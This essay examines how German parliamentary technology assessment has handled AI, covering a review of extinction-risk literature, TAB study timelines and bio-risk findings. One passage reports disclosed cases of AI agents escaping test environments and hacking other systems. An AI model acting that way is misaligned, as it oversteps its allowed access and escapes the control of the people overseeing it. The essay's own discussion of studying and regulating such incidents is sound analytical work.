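Bareis and colleagues, all affiliated with KIT, applied hermeneutic methods to the fear that humanity could lose control of AI and die out as a result. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 81 peer-reviewed works. At least two of the three researchers read each one. They recorded how each work defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and which economic, political and material conditions it considered.

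Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people. A sizeable share linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and their authors tended to assume that machines would acquire these qualities rather than explain how they would. These papers often moved from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses people in most kinds of thinking, without defining AGI well.

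Numerical estimates were very common and hard to reconcile. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two others suggested that progress in language agents could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. Almost nobody discussed who owns the data centres, where the chips come from or who pays for them. The philosopher David Thorstad was one exception. He argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow AI.

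Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", a borrowed term for problems that would be nice to have compared with present ones. They want regulators to focus on how AI is embedded in society now. They also list questions for readers of such forecasts, such as whether the author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI, and whether the argument covers ownership and regulation.

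The review is good evidence that the academic literature neglected the economics and politics of AI, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not cover all scientific views and that publications without peer review dominate this debate, so the best arguments may be missing from the sample. The neglected conditions could also either slow AI down, as a shortage of chips would, or speed it up, as heavy investment does. Rapid progress since 2024 has made Thorstad's expectation of a slowdown less convincing.

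### Who dominates whom?

In an interview, Frigo asks Grunwald about human thinkers in a world "dominated by AI". Grunwald rejects the phrase because AI calculates and has neither a will nor intentions, so it cannot dominate anyone by itself. He says people hand their decisions over to AI systems, trust the results and then speak of the machine's dominance. Speaking this way also hides the role of the companies that build AI for their own purposes. Grunwald calls technology determinism "the ideology of the powerful" because it lets those who steer a technology present its course as fate and escape responsibility.

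This advice is useful to a parliament because a parliament can regulate companies. But a company can be fully responsible for a system it cannot control, and a system can do something nobody wanted without having a will of its own. Grunwald himself warned in 2021 that machine learning can change a system in unintended ways. Parliament can use his argument to decide whom to hold to account, but the argument does not show that the fear of losing control is mistaken.

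### Are the fears true?

Knowing who holds a fear, and why, does not show whether the fear is justified. Carson used a frightening image and wanted to change policy, so a reader who considered only her style and motives would have distrusted her. But DDT did harm birds, and people could establish that only by studying its effects on them. Similarly, a company may exaggerate the danger of its AI product to make it seem powerful, and the product may still be dangerous.

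Bareis and colleagues reply in part that nobody can prove or disprove existential-risk futures, so assessors can judge only how plausible they are. In their view, plausibility depends on premises that connect with empirical reality, so they examine arguments as well as motives. They also accept that speculation can open up new ways of thinking. But even if 81 papers argue badly for a danger, the danger may still be plausible.

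Decision-makers may also need probabilities. A government deciding whether to spend a billion euros on AI safety has to compare this with other uses of the money, and the comparison depends on how likely the harm is. Bareis and colleagues object that numbers give speculation an "aura of perceived objectivity" and push readers towards action. This is a fair objection to precise figures without data behind them, but it is less convincing against a rough range with stated reasons, which would satisfy Grunwald's demand that assessors disclose their assumptions. Advising regulators not to prioritise a risk also involves judging how likely it is, even if nobody writes down a number. Extinction is a special case because it is the one mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. By Collingridge's standard of correctability, even a small chance of it would deserve attention.

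A further difficulty is that studying people's hopes and fears about AI cannot replace evidence of what the systems do. In December 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases are such evidence, but they do not show that AI has a will or that a catastrophe is near. The journals had accepted the review and the interview by January 2026, so neither discusses the cases.

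Grunwald's own rule, that the method should fit the available knowledge, suggests how assessors could respond. They can now use tests, and perhaps forecasts, to study how often agents get out and under what conditions. They need scenarios to explore what a more capable agent could do outside. They can still use hermeneutic TA to explain why people describe such an incident as a rebellion or as an ordinary software fault. Whether companies may test such agents on internet-connected computers is an "if" that Parliament can settle by law without waiting for all the answers.

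## Has parliamentary technology assessment been in time for AI?

An assessment is in time if it reaches members of parliament while they can still decide the matter. Even a study of an outdated AI model can be in time if parliament has not yet passed the law it could inform. By this standard, TAB's record on AI is uneven. It delivered a study of ChatGPT in ten weeks, but had still not listed its report on AI in education as finished more than five years after starting work on it. In several cases, TAB noticed a development early, but parliament ordered a full study only later.

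### The ChatGPT study

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A million people registered within five days, and by early February 2023 the service reportedly had 100 million monthly active users, which took TikTok about nine months to reach. These figures come from *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023), the study that the Bundestag's research committee commissioned from TAB. TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023) and *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) give the dates of the commission and the hearing.

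| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| 10 February 2023 | The committee commissions the study | 72 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 104 |
| 21 April 2023 | The committee publishes the study | 142 |
| 26 April 2023 | The committee holds a public hearing | 147 |

TAB needed 70 days to produce the study, so slightly more than half of the time between ChatGPT's release and the study had passed before anyone ordered it. While Steffen Albrecht was writing, Meta released its LLaMA model, Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, and Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Albrecht took GPT-4 into account but concentrated on the free version of ChatGPT. Politicians were already using ChatGPT, and the answer to one Bundestag member's written question came partly from it, though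 this became known only afterwards.

Albrecht expected language models to automate part of any work that consists of processing text, including programming, and to affect occupations that earlier computers had left largely unchanged. He thought people would operate other software by talking to a chatbot, and he wrote a scenario about an assistant built into office programs. He warned of false statements in fluent prose, of people's tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically, and of disinformation and cheating in exams. He described how development was moving from public research to a few companies with enough money and hardware.

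Most of this has held up, although some of it was already happening. Microsoft had announced an AI assistant for its office programs five weeks before the study appeared. The study was less accurate about the technology's limits. Albrecht listed trouble with logic as a weakness of language models, and in a later article, *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft* (2024), he attributed it to how the systems are built. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 show that this weakness was temporary. The study's summary also doesn't mention AI agents, which the same committee had taken up by 2026.

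The study also did not concentrate on policy options, which TAB normally provides. Albrecht explained that the technology was too young and changing too quickly for that, so he drew up questions for further observation instead. This fits Grunwald's advice for early stages. But the technology already had 100 million users, and the members who had to respond to it received a good description of the problem but little help in choosing what to do.

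The committee discussed the study with outside experts in a televised session. In TAB's report on the year 2023, Grunwald and his deputy Arnold Sauter wrote that the study attracted great political and media attention, but this does not show that it influenced a decision. The timing was good for the most important legal decision then open, the AI Act, on which the European institutions agreed more than seven months later, in December 2023. But the Bundestag does not vote on European laws and can only try to influence the German government's position. The study's best-documented effect was on TAB itself. Grunwald and Sauter said that its success was a further reason to offer short studies regularly.

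### How a request becomes a report

TAB's normal procedure begins with requests from committees and parliamentary groups. According to TAB's leaflet, a group of rapporteurs chooses among these requests by consensus, and the research committee then adopts its decision. The rapporteurs' group has one member from each parliamentary group and usually meets once a month. TAB commissions reports from outside experts, adds its own research and writes a final report with policy options. The rapporteurs and the committee must approve the report before it enters parliamentary debate as an official Bundestag paper. The consensus rule applies throughout, according to TAB's report on 2024 and 2025 (TAB 2026).

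Alongside these full projects, TAB now has faster formats:

- **TA-Kompakt studies** answer a narrower question on a current topic. TAB counts the ChatGPT study among them. Another, on nuclear fusion, began in December 2023 and was due by March 2024.
- **Topic profiles** describe a trend in about ten pages and suggest what TAB could study in more depth. In 2023 the staff chose ten from 36 outlines.
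- **Horizon scanning** is the continuous search for new developments that produces the topic profiles. TAB has done it since 2013.

The formats differ greatly in speed, and so do projects within a format:

| Subject | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | February 2023 | Study in April 2023 | 70 days |
| Biotechnology and AI | September 2024 | Approval and hearing in July 2026 | About 22 months |
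| AI in education | May 2021 at the latest | Not on the list of finished projects in November 2026 | Almost five and a half years so far |
| AI agents | Approved in June 2026 | The work programme runs to the end of 2027 | Up to 18 months |

These times leave out the wait before a project starts, which can be longer than the research. A fast format therefore helps little if parliament orders the study late. The first deepfakes, AI-made fake videos or recordings of real people, appeared in 2017, and TAB finished its short study of them in 2025.

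Horizon scanning is supposed to prevent such delays, and it did find the important developments in AI. TAB's *Application potentials and challenges of artificial intelligence in education* lists a 2022 topic profile on conversational AI systems. In 2024 and 2025 the staff wrote profiles on AI in the creative industries and on "large action models", which operate software on a user's behalf. The committee included full or short studies of AI in culture and of AI agents only in the work programme it adopted in June 2026.

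The horizon scanning that produced these profiles also produced others on flying taxis, hypersonic weapons and energy from space. In 2022, without the benefit of hindsight, a member of parliament had no obvious reason to put chatbots ahead of those topics. Horizon scanning therefore shortens the preparation for a study, but members must still guess which topic will matter, which is Collingridge's information problem.

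The timetable for choosing topics adds to the delay. The committee settled one set of twelve topics by July 2024 and the next on 24 June 2026. TAB reports that the parliamentary groups and committees made about 50 proposals for the second round, which led to three full projects and nine short studies. A development that appears just after a round can wait almost two years unless the committee makes an exception, as it did for ChatGPT. Such exceptions may become the norm because AI is changing so quickly.

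### Two long projects

The project on biotechnology and AI shows that a slow report can still be useful. The Bundestag's defence committee requested it out of concern that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce. The work ran from September 2024 to April 2026, according to EPTA's project database entry, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*. Harald König's report, the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 10 June. The research committee approved it on 8 July, and members discussed it publicly with experts the same day at the Bundestag's *Fachgespräch Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2026).

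The main finding comes from a large laboratory study in which students with little or no experience tried to carry out basic steps for producing a relatively simple virus. Those with language models did no better than those with ordinary internet tools. The models dated from mid-2025 and were about a year old by the time of the hearing. TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, the summary of the report, leaves open whether newer models would help more. It also mentions another study in which students who used several models together came close to or exceeded expert level on written questions. The main finding therefore applies to the models of 2025, and members would be wrong to take it as lasting reassurance.

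The policy options have aged better. One is a European duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. This duty does not depend on any particular AI model, although König warns that toxins redesigned with AI can get past current checks. The option reached parliament in time, because the European law that could introduce the duty was still in preparation. König also proposes that a panel of experts reassess the risk as new findings arrive, and that the authorities then tighten or relax the rules. This is close to what Collingridge meant by a correctable decision. It also makes the report the start of a continuing assessment, which is sensible when the evidence becomes outdated within a year.

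TAB's project on AI in education has gone less well. TAB (2021) invited bids for two expert reports on 27 May 2021, when AI in German education was still at an early stage. TAB explained that the technology's effects "can only be analysed when a larger number of application examples is available". This is Collingridge's information problem in almost his own terms. ChatGPT then gave every pupil with an internet connection an application to try. TAB's staff had to update the expert reports, and they planned to submit the final report in the third quarter of 2025. In May 2026 TAB still expected to finish the project that year, but it was not on TAB's list of finished projects on 21 November.

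The project was also useful because it included the ChatGPT study. TAB could respond in ten weeks partly because people there were already studying AI in education, which supports Decker's case for a standing base of knowledge. But the project's report was supposed to concentrate on vocational training. When the Bundestag's education committee held a public hearing on that subject in October 2026, *Was soll ich werden, ChatGPT?* (2026) ("What should I become, ChatGPT?"), TAB had not yet listed the report as finished.

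### Hearings ahead of the studies

The same thing happened with AI agents. The research committee adopted TAB's study of their potential and risks in June 2026. It held a hearing on the safety of AI in the age of agents, the Bundestag's *Fachgespräch* (2026), 107 days later, on 9 October. Members had to begin without the study, though it can still help them with later decisions.

On 6 November the Bundestag listed an expert hearing on AI and the labour market among its events on technology assessment. Two weeks later TAB's list of finished projects contained no study of AI and jobs, so there is no delivery date to calculate a lag from. A hearing without a study is quick to arrange, and members can question several experts at once. But nobody has sorted the evidence for them beforehand, and they may hear only the opinions of the people they invited.

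Researchers at ITAS had already written about this subject for the Austrian parliament. Their six-page brief on AI, jobs and the loss of skills, written with the Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, appeared in May 2026 (ÖAW-ITA, 2026). It describes the effects on employment as unclear and recommends training and social policy to soften any losses. Even a 200-page report could not settle how many jobs AI will replace, and the brief was available half a year before the hearing in Berlin.

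Cooperation between parliaments can also save time. EPTA (2023) published a joint report on generative AI, which produces text or images, just before its annual conference in Barcelona. The report combined the expertise and views of several parliaments within about a year of ChatGPT's release. National offices face the same models from the same few companies, so they don't each need to explain from scratch how a language model works. The effects on schools or courts differ more between countries, so a joint report can replace less of the national work on them.

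### Is lateness the assessors' fault?

The complaint that assessment comes too late is about as old as parliamentary TA. Full studies by the US Office of Technology Assessment often took one and a half to two years, and critics in Congress objected that some arrived after the vote they were supposed to inform. TAB's project on biotechnology and AI took about as long. Albrecht, a member of TAB's staff, wrote in 2023 that the speed of development was a challenge for political institutions as well as for technology assessment.

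The pacing problem, as applied to parliaments, attributes more of the delay to the institutions. After Germany's early election in 2025, the new research committee first met in May, and the rapporteurs resumed their monthly meetings only in September, when a number of reports were ready for approval. The assessors had done their part, so better methods would not have shortened this delay.

Defenders of TA can answer that early work has effects even if it doesn't lead to a law. Albrecht argued that the committee contributed to the public debate on ChatGPT by publishing the study and holding the hearing. This is plausible, but the public was already debating ChatGPT intensely, so it is hard to tell what the study added. The early call for research into the toxicity of nanoparticles is a better example. An early assessment of AI would have a similar effect if it persuaded a ministry to start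 collecting data on, for example, how many beginners firms hire.

Defenders can also point out that the ChatGPT study had few policy options because it was early and quick. Consensus takes time, but a report that all parliamentary groups have approved gives political opponents a common set of facts, which justifies a few months' delay if they would otherwise argue about whose expert to believe. This is a good reason to approve reports carefully, but a weaker reason to choose most topics in rounds about two years apart, since members can disagree about what to do with AI agents and still agree that somebody should study them soon.

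### Could AI speed up assessment?

Assessors can now use language models, which did not exist when critics first complained that assessments were too slow. Albrecht observed that an assessment consists largely of collecting findings, judging them and rewriting them for a particular audience. Most of these findings are texts, so language models can help with each step. TAB has set up a working group to try out such tools and has issued guidelines for using them at every stage of a study, from design to communicating the results (TAB 2025).

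If AI had halved the 70 days that TAB spent on the ChatGPT study, the study would have appeared 107 days after the release instead of 142. That would have shortened the delay by only a quarter, because the 72 days before the commission would have remained. The saving could be larger for a project of 19 or 20 months, if the time goes into reading and writing rather than waiting for outside experts or new experiments. A better use of AI might be to keep reports current. Staff could let a model search for new studies every week and revise a chapter when the evidence changes, so that a report on AI in education would not become outdated while it waits for approval.

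Grunwald argues that AI can simulate technology assessment but cannot do it, partly on the grounds that it only extends the patterns of the past. However, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that in October 2026 the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. No earlier text contained that proof, so a system trained on past data can produce something new. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a claim about the labour market of 2035 that way. Human assessors have no data from the future either, so this limit applies to all assessment, whether by people or AI.

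His point about participation is stronger. An assessor can ask a model what teachers would think of AI in examinations, and the answer may be accurate, but no teacher has taken part. Teachers who take part can change the question, object to the options and later hold the assessors to their promises. The same applies to members of parliament, whose approval gives a TAB report its standing. But the point applies to only some of the work, since summarising 200 journal articles doesn't require consulting teachers.

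Grunwald's remaining ground is traceability, meaning that readers must be able to follow how the assessors reached a conclusion. The chatbots Albrecht examined invented references and gave different answers to the same question, which would be disqualifying in a report to parliament. But staff can guard against this by opening every source a model cites, keeping a record of what they asked it and deleting whatever they cannot confirm. This checking may use up much of the time the model saved.
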